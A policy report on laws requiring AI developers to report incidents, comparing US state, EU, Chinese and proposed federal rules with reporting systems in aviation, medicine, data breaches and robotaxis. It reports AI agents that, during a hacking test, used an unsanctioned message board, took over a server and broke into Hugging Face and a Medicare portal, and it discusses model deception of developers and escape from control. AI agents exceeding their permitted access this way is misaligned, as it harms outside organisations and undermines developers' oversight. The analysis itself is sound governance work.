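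A general warning can also leave the public unable to judge the danger. When Anthropic switched off Fable 5, its customers knew that someone had found a jailbreak, but they could not tell whether it was a national emergency or a routine request to repair code. Moussouris could give an informed opinion because Anthropic had chosen to show her the report. A coordination centre would need reviewers whom neither the developer nor the government had picked.

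## What must AI developers report by law?

Several governments require AI developers to report certain incidents, but these rules would have covered few of the events that made news in 2026. California's law took effect in January 2026, and similar laws in New York and Illinois begin on 1 January 2027. The European Union imposes a broader duty, and China has a general rule on reporting cybersecurity incidents that can cover AI. The US federal government has asked developers to report incidents, but no general federal law requires them to.

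### The main rules

The California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025), usually called SB 53, applies to frontier developers, which are companies that have trained, or begun to train, a general-purpose model using more than 10²⁶ computing operations. "Large" frontier developers, those with annual revenue above $500 million, have additional duties.

The New York State Senate's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act* and the Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* share the same thresholds and much of their wording. New York's governor signed the final version of the RAISE Act on 27 March 2026, according to the law firm Wiley's *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models* (2026). Illinois's governor signed the other act on 6 July, according to Digital Policy Alert's *Cybersecurity regulation in Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures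 Act (SB0315)*.

The EU's AI Act sets its threshold at a tenth of California's. It presumes that a general-purpose model poses "systemic risk" if training it took more than 10²⁵ operations. Article 55 requires the developers of such models to report serious incidents to the AI Office, part of the European Commission. A voluntary Code of Practice, published in July 2025, explains in more detail how to comply. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google signed it, xAI signed only the chapter on safety and security, and Meta refused. Companies that haven't signed must still obey Article 55 and show in some other way that they comply.

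Article 73 of the same Act imposes a separate reporting duty on makers of "high-risk" AI systems, such as software that ranks job applicants. The EU has put off most of its rules for these systems until the end of 2027 or later, so Article 73 has had little effect so far.

| Law | Who must report | What triggers a report | Deadline | Who receives it | What the public sees | Maximum penalty |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
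| California, SB 53 | Frontier developers | Death or injury from stolen weights or loss of control; catastrophic harm; some deception of the developer | 15 days; 24 hours if lives are in danger | Office of Emergency Services; in an emergency, a suitable authority such as the police | Anonymised yearly figures from 2027 | $1 million per violation |
| New York, RAISE Act | Frontier developers | Same as California | 72 hours; 24 hours if lives are in danger | An office in the Department of Financial Services; same emergency rule | Anonymised yearly figures from 2028 | $1 million, then $3 million for each later violation |
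| Illinois, SB 315 | Frontier developers | Same as California | 72 hours; 24 hours if lives are in danger | The state's emergency agency and attorney general; same emergency rule | Anonymised yearly figures from 2029 | $1 million, then $3 million for each later violation |
| EU, Article 55 and the Code | Developers of general-purpose models with systemic risk | Serious incidents; the Code adds serious cybersecurity breaches | "Without undue delay"; 2 to 15 days under the Code | AI Office and, where appropriate, national authorities | No duty to publish reports | 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher |
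| EU, Article 73 | Makers of high-risk AI systems | Serious incidents | 15 days; 10 for a death; 2 for critical infrastructure | National market authorities | No duty to publish reports | Set by each country |
| China, cybersecurity incident measures | Network operators | Incidents above a set level of severity | 1 to 4 hours for most operators | Internet regulator, police or the regulator of the industry | No duty to publish reports | Set by other laws; heavier for harmful concealment |

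In the three American states, the penalties in the table apply only to large frontier developers. A start-up that trains a big enough model must also report incidents, but the attorney general can't seek these fines if it doesn't. The fines are small even for a large developer. California's maximum of $1 million is 0.2% of annual revenue for a company just over the $500 million revenue threshold, while the same company could owe €15 million in Europe.

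California's first draft set the maximum penalty at $10 million, according to San Francisco Public Press' *California's AI Safety Law Beats New York's to Finish Line*. New York's original bill allowed up to $30 million for repeat offences, ten times the amount in the final law.

### What developers must publish before release

SB 53 treats publishing information about risks and reporting incidents as separate duties. A frontier developer must publish a transparency report before or when it releases a new model. Smaller companies need to include little more than the release date, languages, intended uses and restrictions. Large developers must also summarise their assessments of catastrophic risk, the results, and how far outside evaluators took part. A system card containing this information is enough, so the law mainly requires large developers to keep doing what most of them were already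 doing.

California's law requires developers to continue only the part of this disclosure that concerns catastrophic risk. A "catastrophic risk" is a foreseeable risk that a model will contribute to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or to more than $1 billion in property damage, in a single incident. The incident must also involve the model helping to make a weapon of mass destruction, committing a cyberattack or serious crime without meaningful human oversight, or escaping its developer's or user's control. Most of the weaknesses in recent system cards are unrelated to these risks. xAI could have left out the rise in Grok 4.1's sycophancy, and Anthropic could have left out Opus 5.5's poorer answers about illegal drugs. The California Legislature encouraged developers to disclose more but did not require it.

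A developer must publish a transparency report once someone outside the company can use the model, so OpenAI did not have to publish one on GPT-6.1 Astra after shelving it. For models used only inside the company, a large developer must send the Office of Emergency Services a confidential summary of its catastrophic-risk assessments, normally every three months. The developer may choose another reasonable schedule in California, but needs the state's agreement to do so in New York.

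Developers must also publish a report for a "substantially modified" model, but each developer describes in its own published framework how it decides whether a change is substantial. A developer releasing an update like the one that made GPT-4o flatter its users would use its own criteria to decide whether to publish a report.

In that framework, a large developer explains how it assesses and reduces catastrophic risks. The law requires the developer to follow its framework, so the attorney general can seek a fine if it doesn't. This gives legal force to commitments that used to be voluntary. However, the developer can weaken its framework as long as it publishes the new version and a justification within 30 days.

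All three states prohibit materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk, except reasonable ones made in good faith. They also let developers redact documents to protect trade secrets, cybersecurity, public safety or national security. A developer must describe what kind of information it removed and why, as far as those concerns allow, and keep the unredacted version for five years.

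From 2028, Illinois will require large developers to hire an independent auditor every year. The auditor must have no financial interest in the developer. The developer must give the auditor access to unredacted documents, but can restrict note-taking and require that the documents be read on the developer's premises. The developer then has 30 days to publish the auditor's report, with redactions. This is a stronger check than METR's reviews of recent models, since OpenAI's staff could veto what METR published. But the auditor will mainly check whether the developer followed the rules on frameworks and transparency reports, not whether its models are safe.

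In Europe, companies that have signed the Code of Practice send the regulator, the AI Office, a detailed report on each model before putting it on the market. They have to publish a summary only if this is necessary to assess or reduce systemic risks.

### Why California did not require a report on Hugging Face

On 10 August 2026, Jonathan Snow, a deputy director at California's Office of Emergency Services, told a legislative hearing that OpenAI's hack of Hugging Face "did not meet the threshold" for a report under SB 53, according to Mission Local. SB 53 requires reports of "critical safety incidents", and the California Legislature defined these as any of four events:

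- unauthorised access to a frontier model's weights, or their theft or alteration, that results in death or bodily injury;
- harm from a catastrophic risk that has materialised;
- loss of control of a frontier model that causes death or bodily injury;
- a model's use of deception against its developer to subvert the company's controls or monitoring, in a way that "demonstrates materially increased catastrophic risk" and outside a test designed to bring out this behaviour.

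OpenAI lost control of its agents in the ordinary sense, but the provision on loss of control does not apply to the breach because it only covers incidents "causing death or bodily injury", and nobody was hurt. The provision on catastrophic risk includes both cyberattacks without human oversight and models that evade their developer's control in its definition. The breach fits both descriptions but was far too small to meet the $1 billion threshold, which counts damage to property but not a fall in the value of a company's shares.

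Only the provision on deception can apply before anyone has been harmed, and it is the hardest to rule out here. The agents had used an unsanctioned message board and taken over an internal server. OpenAI was testing their hacking skills, but a hacking test isn't obviously "designed to elicit" deception of the company that runs it. However, an agent can get past a barrier without deceiving anyone. It is also debatable whether the episode showed a materially higher risk of catastrophe. Snow gave his answer 16 days before OpenAI, METR and Redwood Research published their detailed reports, so most of the public evidence on this question came later.

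California's lawmakers considered a broader definition. San Francisco Public Press reported that they weakened a provision on reporting hacking so that it covered only cases of physical harm. SB 53's whistleblower protections still define a critical safety incident more broadly, to include the theft of model weights that leads only to property damage.

The narrow definition also fits poorly with the law's stated purpose. The legislature wrote that timely reports would keep the authorities informed of "ongoing and emerging risks". An agent that breaks into another company without hurting anyone is a good example of an emerging risk.

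New York's original bill would have required reports even when there was only a potential for serious harm. The final version adopted California's definition instead, as did Illinois. If the same breach happened in 2027, the 72-hour deadline in those states would not apply, because the developer would not have to report the breach.

These rules can produce odd results. Suppose an agent escapes its developer's control and steals $900 million from a bank. If the agent did not deceive the developer in the way the law describes, the developer would not have to report the theft in any of the three states. It would have to file a report in all three if a runaway agent caused a traffic accident in which one passenger broke an arm.

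### Why OpenAI told the EU

GovAI notes that OpenAI notified the EU authorities about Hugging Face. The AI Act defines a serious incident as one that directly or indirectly leads to death or serious harm to someone's health, serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure, a breach of EU rules that protect fundamental rights, or serious harm to property or the environment. It sets no minimum number of victims or sum of money.

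The Code of Practice is more specific about hacking. Companies that have signed it have five days to report a "serious cybersecurity breach", which expressly includes cyberattacks and a model copying its own weights. That wording fits an agent's attack on another company's servers, even if nobody is injured. OpenAI realised on 20 July that its own agents were responsible, so a five-day deadline would have run out on 25 July.

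It is less certain that EU law obliged OpenAI to report. The EU's rules covered the event, but they may not have covered the model. The AI Act's definition of a general-purpose model excludes models used for research, development or prototyping before they go on the market, and the most troublesome model in the attack was an internal prototype. A lawyer could also argue that a cybersecurity breach has to cause one of the harms listed in the Act before the Code's deadline applies. California's SB 53 covered the model, since it has no exception for prototypes and a report must state whether the incident involved internal use, but it did not cover the event.

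OpenAI may have notified the EU simply to be cautious. The Commission could not have fined OpenAI in July, because its power to fine developers of general-purpose models began on 2 August 2026.

### When the deadline starts and who is told

In California a developer must report a critical safety incident within 15 days of "discovering" it. In Illinois it must report within 72 hours of learning enough to form a "reasonable belief" that an incident has occurred, and the New York State Senate used the same test. The difference could matter to a company that wants to investigate before reporting. OpenAI had the Medicare breach on record by 12 August. If the breach had been reportable under New York's law, the deadline would probably have been about 15 August, almost four weeks before OpenAI told the Australian government.

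The American reports can be very short. A developer must give the date, explain why the event counts as a critical safety incident, and add a "short and plain statement" of what happened. California and New York also require the developer to say whether the model was in internal use. Sending further details later is optional. The EU's Code requires much more: an analysis of the root cause, an update at least every four weeks until the company has resolved the incident, and a final report within 60 days after that. But GovAI points out that the EU does not require an independent investigation or make developers routinely share lessons with one another.

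None of the three state laws requires a developer to tell the victim. A company can comply by reporting to an emergency agency in Sacramento while an organisation like Services Australia remains unaware that an AI agent has been in its files. The 24-hour rule for emergencies is only a partial exception, because the developer must tell a suitable authority, which may not be in contact with the people in danger.

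The public will usually not see the reports either. All three states exempt them from public-records requests. California's reason is that releasing them might threaten public safety or interfere with the response to an incident. The states will instead publish anonymised figures once a year. With a definition this narrow, there may be only one or two incidents to count, and other developers would learn very little from such a small total.

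Members of the public can send reports to the same state agencies, so Hugging Face could have filed one itself. But the agencies only have to review reports from developers.

SB 53 prohibits frontier developers from punishing employees who warn the attorney general, a federal authority or certain colleagues about a specific and substantial danger from a catastrophic risk. This protection covers only employees whose job includes assessing, managing or addressing the risk of critical safety incidents, although other staff can rely on California's general whistleblower law. SB 53 does not give either group a right to tell a journalist.

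### China's general rule

China has no law specifically for reporting frontier AI incidents. Convergence Analysis (2024), an AI governance research group, described a December 2023 draft rule that would have given companies one hour to report any cybersecurity incident in the top three of four severity levels. The final measures, which took effect on 1 November 2025, keep the one-hour limit for critical infrastructure operators but give most other companies four hours.

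These deadlines are far shorter than those in the West, and the thresholds are lower. An incident can be reportable without injuring anyone if it causes direct losses of more than 5 million yuan (about $700,000) or leaks the personal data of more than a million people.

But the duty falls on whoever operates the affected network. If an American developer's agent broke into a Chinese company, the Chinese company would have to report it. The developer would not, unless the incident had also damaged its own network in China. After the attack on Hugging Face, such a rule would have required a report from Hugging Face, the one party that disclosed quickly anyway. OpenAI, not Services Australia, noticed the Medicare portal breach, and the rule would not have required a report until Services Australia noticed it.

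China's 2023 rules for generative AI, quoted by Convergence Analysis, also require a provider that discovers illegal content to stop the model from producing or spreading it, take corrective measures such as further training, and report to the authorities. This duty applies even if no one has been harmed, so it is closer to reporting a flaw than anything in the American laws. However, illegal content in China includes political speech that the government forbids, so the rule serves censorship as well as safety.

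### What the US federal government can require

In September 2026 the news channel CNA explained that no single US federal law specifically targets companies such as OpenAI and Anthropic. A developer that finds alarming behaviour in testing may have no clear duty to tell anyone unless the event falls under another law. For example, a listed company must disclose a cybersecurity incident within four business days of deciding that it is material to investors. Neither OpenAI nor Anthropic was listed in July, though Anthropic filed for a public offering in October. All 50 states require companies to notify people whose personal data has leaked, but an AI agent can break into a system without exposing personal data.

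The Federal Trade Commission can also act against a company that deceives customers about the safety of its product, such as by concealing a known weakness. This makes false assurances risky for a developer, but it doesn't require the developer to disclose flaws unprompted.

In October, the White House's Super Intelligence Force demanded immediate disclosure but did not state a penalty. A task force's announcement cannot create a legal duty. To create one, Congress would have to pass a law, or an agency would have to issue a rule under an existing law.

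The task force has put Emil Michael, a senior Pentagon official, in charge of designing its reporting process. According to Hoefer, the task force is concerned with breaches, hacks and jailbreaks, so the process could cover more than the practices that NIST, the NSA and CISA published that month.

The agencies advise developers to respond to control incidents by keeping logs that nobody can secretly alter, preserving the evidence, reconstructing what the agents did, finding the root cause and strengthening the controls before restarting the system. The attack on Hugging Face easily fits their definition of a control incident, which does not require any effect outside the developer's company. Developers do not have to follow this guidance, although it describes the case better than any other federal document.

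The federal practices could become legally binding indirectly. All three states let a frontier developer meet the state's reporting duty by complying with a federal law, regulation or guidance document that the state has approved as at least roughly as strict. A developer that chooses this option breaks state law if it fails to meet the federal standard. So far, however, reporting under the federal practices is voluntary, so a state would have difficulty treating them as equivalent to a 72-hour reporting deadline.

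By mid-November the task force had reportedly changed its approach. Emergent's *White House Eases AI Liability to Boost Incident Reporting* says the task force advised federal agencies to limit regulatory liability for the next 12 months, and possibly longer, for AI companies that voluntarily report critical incidents. Officials apparently feared that the usual enforcement standards discouraged companies from sharing information. Hoefer also describes this problem, explaining that a candid report records what the company knew and when, which is useful to prosecutors and plaintiffs' lawyers as well as engineers.

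There are reasons to doubt this account. Emergent sells tools for building software, and it attributes the news to an unnamed administration official. It describes a closed-door meeting on a Thursday but also says the task force officially announced the advice on 14 November, which was a Saturday. Even if the account is accurate, advice to federal agencies does not bind state attorneys general or stop victims from suing. A developer's lawyers would probably want the promise in writing from each agency before relying on it.

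### Bills before Congress

Three proposals would create a federal duty to report AI incidents. None of them had become law by early December 2026.

| | AI Incident Reporting Act | FRONTIER Act | Anthropic's draft |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who would report | Developers of models chosen by the Commerce Department | Frontier developers | Developers of very large models with over $500 million a year in AI revenue or $1 billion in AI research spending |
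| What they would report | Dangerous capabilities, security breaches and safety incidents | AI incidents, including cybersecurity incidents | Major safety incidents |
| Notable deadline | 7 days from discovery | Still under revision | 72 hours for outside evaluators who find an imminent risk |
| Latest known status | Introduced on 25 June | Under revision on 1 December | Private draft on 5 November |

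Nathaniel Moran, a Republican congressman from Texas, introduced the AI Incident Reporting Act. According to PYMNTS's *House Bill Would Require Frontier AI Developers to Report Dangerous Activity* (2026), the bill would require developers to report dangerous capabilities as well as incidents, so they could have to report before anything had gone wrong. The Commerce Department would have 48 hours to pass the most serious cases on to congressional leaders and the relevant committee chairs. It would also decide which models the law covered and set the thresholds for reporting, after consulting developers and other experts. The bill's effect would depend heavily on those thresholds. If the department copied California's definition, an attack like the one on Hugging Face could again be exempt from reporting.

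Jay Obernolte, a California Republican, introduced the FRONTIER Act in June with Democratic co-author Lori Trahan, and it gained 11 co-sponsors from both parties. Crowell & Moring's *Priorities And Prospects For AI Legislation In The New Congress* (2026) says the bill would require incident reports, independent audits and continuing safety assessments. The commerce secretary could also suspend the development or use of a model that presents "an imminent catastrophic risk".

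According to *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026), Trahan is rewriting the FRONTIER Act and may go ahead without Obernolte, who has not agreed to the changes. Her version would expand incident reporting and add disclosure rules for AI systems that help build their successors. It would override only state laws that are less strict.

Anthropic has shared its own draft AI safety bill with members of Congress. Baker Botts' *Anthropic Proposes Its Own AI Safety Bill* (2026) explains that developers would report major safety incidents to the Commerce Department, and that registered outside evaluators would review each developer regularly. The evaluators would have to tell the department about certain imminent risks within 72 hours. This duty could matter greatly to evaluators who have signed non-disclosure agreements.

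The draft would also protect developers. It would override some state laws on risk disclosure, outside evaluation and incident reporting. Only the Commerce Department could try to block a model, and it would need an order from a federal judge in Washington. The model would have to pose a risk of more than $1 billion in damage, or more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, from a biological weapon, a cyberattack or the model's escape. Anthropic has an interest in such limits because it had to switch off Fable 5 in June after the department sent it a letter.

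Other proposals are less developed or less demanding. Senator Maria Cantwell has published a framework that would require prompt reports when a developer loses control of autonomous agents or a critical safeguard fails. That wording would plainly cover Hugging Face. Representative Deborah Ross's bill concerns flaws as well as incidents, but would only make voluntary reporting easier.

Democrats won both houses of Congress in November 2026, and Lau and colleagues expect them to investigate how AI companies disclose safety incidents. Moran will be in the minority, but he co-chairs a new cross-party House group that plans to help write AI legislation. Any bill will still need President Trump's signature or a two-thirds majority in both houses. Sponsors will have to reintroduce any bills left unfinished when the present Congress ends on 3 January 2027.

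## How well do incident-reporting systems work in other industries?

The laws on AI incidents are too new for anyone to have measured their effects, but aviation, medicine, data protection and road safety have had comparable systems for years. These systems collect a great many reports, some of which have led to repairs. It is harder to show that reporting reduces harm. The best attempts to measure this concern American data-breach laws, and their results conflict.

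*Designing Incident Reporting Systems for Harms from General-Purpose AI* (Wei and Heim, 2025) compares reporting systems in nine American industries, including nuclear power, rail and health care. A system can help people learn from mistakes or hold companies responsible for them, but few do both, because people tend to keep quiet about mistakes that might get them fined.

Wei and Heim's framework describes any reporting system by its goal, who sends and receives reports, which kinds of incident it covers, how close to harm an event must come to count, whether reporting is mandatory, who learns the reporter's identity, and what happens after a report is made. Four American systems differ considerably on these points.

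| System | Who reports | What they report | Deadline | Who receives it | What the public sees |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Aviation Safety Reporting System (ASRS) | Pilots, controllers, mechanics and others, voluntarily | Anything they think unsafe | 10 days, to qualify for protection | NASA | Reports without names |
| Medical-device reporting | Makers and hospitals, by law | Deaths and serious injuries; makers also report dangerous malfunctions | 30 days for makers; 5 working days if urgent action is needed | Food and Drug Administration (FDA); hospitals report injuries to the maker | A database of reports |
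| Data-breach laws | Organisations that lose personal data | The breach and the kind of data lost | Varies by state | The people affected; in many states also a regulator | Notices, in some states |
| Automated-vehicle crash reports | Makers and operators, by federal order | Crashes with automation on, or on shortly before | 1 day for serious crashes until 2025, then 5 | National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA) | Crash data, partly redacted |

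### Aviation: confidential reports to NASA

On 1 December 1974 a TWA airliner descended too early on its way to Dulles airport, near Washington, and hit a mountain, killing all 92 people on board. Six weeks earlier a United Airlines crew had misunderstood the same approach instructions and narrowly missed the same mountain. United warned its own pilots, but the warning did not reach TWA's.

The Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) set up a reporting programme in 1975. Pilots were reluctant to admit mistakes to the agency that could take away their licences, so NASA, which does not regulate airlines, took over collecting the reports in 1976.

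If a pilot reports a mistake to NASA within ten days, the FAA can still find that the pilot broke a rule, but it will not normally impose a fine or suspend the pilot's licence. This protection does not cover deliberate violations, crimes or accidents, or anyone the FAA has found in violation in the previous five years. NASA's analysts read the report and sometimes phone the reporter for details. They then remove the names, add the report to a public database, and send an alert if something needs fixing.

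ASRS has received more than two million reports. Wei and Heim write that many people consider it the gold standard for voluntary reporting. They attribute its success to four things: NASA is independent, it removes names from reports, reporters get limited protection from penalties, and the FAA involved the industry early.

These plausibly explain why people use the system, but there is no comparable estimate of how many accidents it has prevented. American airlines have become much safer since 1976, but they also acquired better engines, simulators and collision warnings. The number of reports also cannot show how common a danger is, because people choose what to report, and a pilot who fears a penalty has an extra reason to file.

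Wei and Heim cite a study of another FAA reporting system, which estimated that 91% of collisions between commercial aircraft and wildlife reached the agency's records. Most reports came through one central system, but at least ten others contributed. Air traffic staff supplied 7% of the reports and added information to another 7%. The reporting rate may be high partly because bird strikes are easy to recognise and rarely embarrass anyone.

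American railways copied ASRS with much less success. NASA also runs the railways' confidential reporting system, but only 23 of about 800 companies had joined by 2022, and some left because they thought it ineffective. Having a trusted organisation receive reports is therefore not enough if companies can decline to take part.

Even a report that reaches the public may not lead to any change. In March 2019, the *Dallas Morning News* found at least five complaints from pilots about the Boeing 737 MAX in the ASRS database. In November 2018, after the first crash and four months before the second, one captain had called the flight manual "inadequate and almost criminally insufficient". Some complaints described problems that occurred with the autopilot on, when MCAS does not operate, so those problems may have had a different cause.

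### Medical devices: compulsory reports, often late or hidden

The Therac-25 accidents showed that the FDA depended heavily on manufacturers to learn of injuries, and it still does. Wei and Heim cite an estimate that device makers file about 90% of the reports in the agency's central database because the law requires them to.

Many reports of medical device incidents arrive late. In a 2025 *BMJ* study, Everhart and colleagues examined about 4.4 million reports from 2019 to 2022. Manufacturers had filed 71% within 30 days of learning of the event, and about 9% after more than six months. Most of the rest had missing or invalid dates, so the true share of late reports may be higher.

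A study of filed reports misses the ones that makers never sent, which tend to emerge through a recall or a prosecution. In June 2021 the Dutch company Philips recalled millions of breathing machines because foam inside them could break down and enter the user's airway. The FDA had received 30 reports linked to the foam in the ten years before April 2021 and received more than 116,000 in the next three years. ProPublica and the *Pittsburgh Post-Gazette* reported in 2023 that Philips had received more than 3,700 complaints before the recall and withheld most of them from the agency. Philips said it had judged complaints case by case.

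Publicity and lawsuits explain much of the later increase in reports, and a report does not prove that the foam caused an illness. But the figures show that a regulator can infer little from a small number of reports. Thirty reports in ten years might mean that a device is safe, or that its maker decided most complaints did not need to be reported.

Prosecutors sometimes charge companies that fail to report incidents. In 2018 the Japanese company Olympus pleaded guilty over its failure to file required reports on infections linked to its duodenoscopes, which doctors pass down the throat to examine the small intestine. It agreed to pay $85 million.

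The FDA kept millions of reports out of its public database. From the late 1990s, it let some device makers send periodic summaries of familiar problems instead of individual reports, which saved work for both sides. It did not publish the summaries, and many doctors did not know they existed. Christina Jewett of Kaiser Health News revealed the scale of the programme in March 2019. In 2016, nearly 10,000 reports of surgical stapler malfunctions went into a hidden database, while the public one received 84 reports of stapler injuries or malfunctions, fewer than 1% of the total.

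The FDA ended the programme and, in June 2019, published records of about 5.7 million incidents. Two years later it tightened its rules for surgical staplers and required makers to test them more thoroughly. The FDA already had the reports when it let makers sell staplers under the weaker rules, but surgeons, journalists and patients could not see them until 2019.

### Data breaches: what happened when states passed laws at different times

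California's law on data breaches took effect in 2003, and by 2018 every US state had one. These laws require an organisation to tell people when it has lost their personal data. Supporters expected that people could then protect themselves, for instance by freezing their credit, and that companies would improve security to avoid sending embarrassing letters.

Because states adopted breach-notification laws in different years, researchers could compare states that had a law with those that did not yet have one. *Do Data Breach Notification Laws Work?* (Kesari, 2024) illustrates this with Colorado, which had adopted a law, and New Mexico, which had not. Between 2006 and 2007, identity-theft reports fell from 92.5 to 89 per 100,000 people in Colorado and rose from 83 to 87.5 in New Mexico. If Colorado would otherwise have followed New Mexico's trend, the law reduced its rate by 8 reports per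 100,000.

A comparison of two states is weak evidence, because something else might have changed in Colorado that year. Romanosky, Telang and Acquisti (2011), in *Do data breach disclosure laws reduce identity theft?*, extended the comparison to all 50 states from 2002 to 2009, using consumers' reports to the Federal Trade Commission. They adjusted for lasting differences between states, nationwide changes, income, unemployment and other kinds of fraud. They estimated that the laws reduced identity theft by 6.1% on average.

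In an earlier draft, Romanosky and colleagues estimated the reduction at 5.7%, with a 95% confidence interval from 1.7% to 9.8%, so the effect is probably real but could be very small. They checked whether states with more identity theft had passed laws sooner, which would have distorted the comparison, and found no such pattern. Stricter laws did not seem to work better than weaker ones.

The 6% average fall is measured across all identity thefts, including those from stolen wallets, but the laws can affect only thefts that begin with a breach. If breaches led to 35% of identity thefts, the highest share that Romanosky and colleagues cite, a 6.1% fall in the total would mean that thefts from breaches fell by about 17%. The laws may also have helped people in states without one, because a national company that has to notify its Californian customers of breaches may improve its security everywhere.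 The comparison between states would miss that benefit.

By contrast, Vaaler and Greenwood (2023), in *Do US State Breach Notification Laws Decrease Firm Data Breaches?*, followed the laws until every state had one and found no systematic evidence that breaches had decreased. The number of known breaches is a poor measure because the laws make companies reveal breaches they would once have concealed, and Romanosky and colleagues had avoided it for that reason. But according to Kesari, Vaaler and Greenwood also found no effect on identity-theft reports, and companies revealing more breaches does not explain that result.

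Kesari studied the provisions of the laws separately. He compared each state that adopted a provision with a weighted average of other states whose earlier figures had followed a similar path.

| Provision | Average change in identity-theft reports |
|---|---|
| Tell the people affected | −5.6% |
| Also tell a state regulator | −9.6% |
| Also tell credit-reporting agencies | −7.7% |
| Meet a fixed deadline | −9.3% |
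| Let consumers sue | −3.4% |
| Report encrypted data if the thief also took the key | −11.5% |
| Report even when the company thinks the risk is low | +4.9% |

The estimates come from different groups of states and different years, so subtracting one row from another would be wrong. Kesari's summary gives no margins of error. Identity theft rose in some states after they adopted provisions that appeared to work on average.

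The last row might mean that people who receive too many warnings stop reading them. It might also mean that warned customers look harder for identity theft and report more of it, though Kesari doubts this. Sullivan and Maniff of the Kansas City Fed (2016) agreed that notifying regulators seemed to help. But according to Kesari, they found that letting companies stay silent about low-risk breaches was associated with more identity theft. They also disagreed with him about deadlines and encrypted data.

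It is unclear how the laws work, or whether they do. Romanosky and colleagues noted that after a breach at the data broker ChoicePoint, fewer than 10% of the 163,000 people notified used the free credit monitoring they were offered. *Sound and Fury, Signifying Nothing?* (Hydari, Liang and Telang, 2024) tested whether companies have reason to fear their customers' reaction. Telang had also worked on the 2011 study.

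In September 2014 the security journalist Brian Krebs revealed that criminals had stolen card numbers from the retailer Home Depot, which later put the total at 56 million. Hydari and colleagues examined debit-card sales at 302 Home Depot stores over 20 weeks. Sales at the 188 stores within three miles of a Lowe's, Home Depot's main competitor, did no worse than sales at the other 114, even though angry customers could easily switch to the Lowe's.

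That result is weaker than the paper's title suggests. The sales estimate is too imprecise to rule out a fall of around 15%. The estimate for customer visits is more precise, and makes a fall of much more than 5% unlikely. The comparison would also miss customers who stayed away from Home Depot everywhere. Still, if the theft of 56 million card numbers did not drive away many shoppers, fear of losing customers is probably not what makes breach laws work.

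### Automated vehicles: the fact that Cruise left out

In June 2021 NHTSA ordered companies to report crashes in which an automated driving system or an advanced driver-assistance system was on at any point in the 30 seconds before the crash. Like the early-warning rules in the TREAD Act, the order requires a report even if nobody has concluded that the vehicle is defective.

On 2 October 2023 a human driver in San Francisco hit a pedestrian and threw her into the path of a driverless car. The car belonged to Cruise, a robotaxi company controlled by General Motors. It ran her over and stopped, then tried to pull over, dragging her about 20 feet. She survived with serious injuries.

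Cruise's first reports to NHTSA described the collision but left out the dragging. Cruise also showed journalists a video that ended before the car moved again. California's motor vehicle department said Cruise had not shown it the dragging either, and that it learned of the dragging from another government agency. Cruise disputed the department's account. On 24 October the department suspended Cruise's permits to run driverless cars.

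Quinn Emanuel, a law firm that Cruise hired to investigate, found that more than 100 employees had known about the dragging before the company met regulators on 3 October. Managers had planned to play the full video and let officials see the dragging for themselves, but a bad internet connection interrupted the video in some meetings, and nobody from Cruise mentioned the dragging. The firm blamed poor leadership and an "us versus them" attitude towards regulators.

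In 2024 Cruise agreed to pay NHTSA $1.5 million for the incomplete reports, and separately agreed to pay a $500,000 criminal fine for a false report. California's utilities regulator fined it another $112,500. These sums were tiny for a company on which General Motors had spent more than $10 billion. The suspension cost far more, because it stopped the driverless service in California, and Cruise soon halted operations across the country. General Motors stopped funding the robotaxi business in December 2024.

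The reporting duty made it punishable to omit the dragging, whereas Boeing had broken no rule by not disclosing its ten-second test result. But the form did not reveal the dragging. It emerged because the car had recorded it and officials who compared notes discovered that some of them had not been told.

NHTSA's crash figures are also easy to misread. In the first set, published in June 2022, Tesla accounted for 273 of the 392 crashes involving driver assistance. Tesla had many such cars on the road, and those cars automatically sent the company crash data that some competitors did not collect. NHTSA warned against using the totals to compare companies. Outsiders can calculate a crash rate only if a company also publishes its mileage, as Waymo does. There is no good estimate of how many crashes, if any, the reporting order has prevented.

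### Which features seem to matter?

Who should receive reports seems to depend on whether reporting is voluntary or compulsory. ASRS relies on individuals to volunteer mistakes that nobody else may have noticed, and they do so because NASA can't punish anyone. Breach laws require organisations to report, and Kesari's results support notifying a regulator that can punish them. Wei and Heim found the same division across their nine industries, where regulators usually receive compulsory reports from companies and other bodies often handle voluntary ones. The case for NASA's role rests on experience and expert judgement, while Kesari measured an effect, though the estimate is disputed.

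Legal protection for reporters has similar support. In a survey that Wei and Heim cite, 72% of physicians said they would be more likely to report an incident if lawyers could not obtain the report. But people don't always do what they say they will in surveys, and most railway companies did not join a reporting system that offered confidentiality. Wei and Heim suggest that penalties for failing to report may be effective in compulsory systems. The Olympus and Cruise cases show that such penalties exist, but we can't tell how many other companies they persuaded to report.

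Near misses are far more common than accidents. Wei and Heim cite a hospital study in which 82% of reported incidents did no harm and fewer than 1% did major harm. The same mistake can cause both, as the two flights near Dulles showed, so a warning about the near miss might have prevented the accident. However, the most common near misses may not help predict the worst accidents. A hospital could collect thousands of reports about patients who nearly fell out of bed and learn nothing about its radiation machine. The argument for collecting near-miss reports rests on cases like Dulles and on the judgement of safety experts, not on any measured effect from the four American systems.

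Incident reports are of little use until someone investigates them. Dixon and Frase (2024), in *An Argument for Hybrid AI Incident Reporting*, consider independent investigation one of the main strengths of transport safety. The National Transportation Safety Board investigates crashes but can't fine anyone or write regulations. Companies cooperate partly because participants get access to the findings. Health care has been less systematic. Dixon and Frase found that voluntary reporting there missed incidents and produced data that researchers could not compare. These conclusions are reasoned from case histories, since nobody can directly measure how many more aircraft would have crashed without the board.

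The wording of a rule also affects what companies disclose. According to Wei and Heim, car makers exploited vague requirements by giving NHTSA confusing answers and denying that problems were related to safety. The Philips complaints raise the same problem, because the manufacturer is the first to decide whether an event should be reported.

### How AI developers differ

Only a few companies train the most capable AI models, so removing a company's name from a report may not hide its identity. If NASA published an anonymous account of the Hugging Face attack, most people in the industry could guess whose agents were involved.

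ASRS persuades pilots to describe mistakes that may have left no other trace. An AI company needs less help to find out what happened, because it can keep a transcript of everything its agent did. The difficulty is getting the company to search the transcripts and share what it finds. Protecting individual employees would not be enough to achieve that, though it could help when staff notice something that managers want to ignore.

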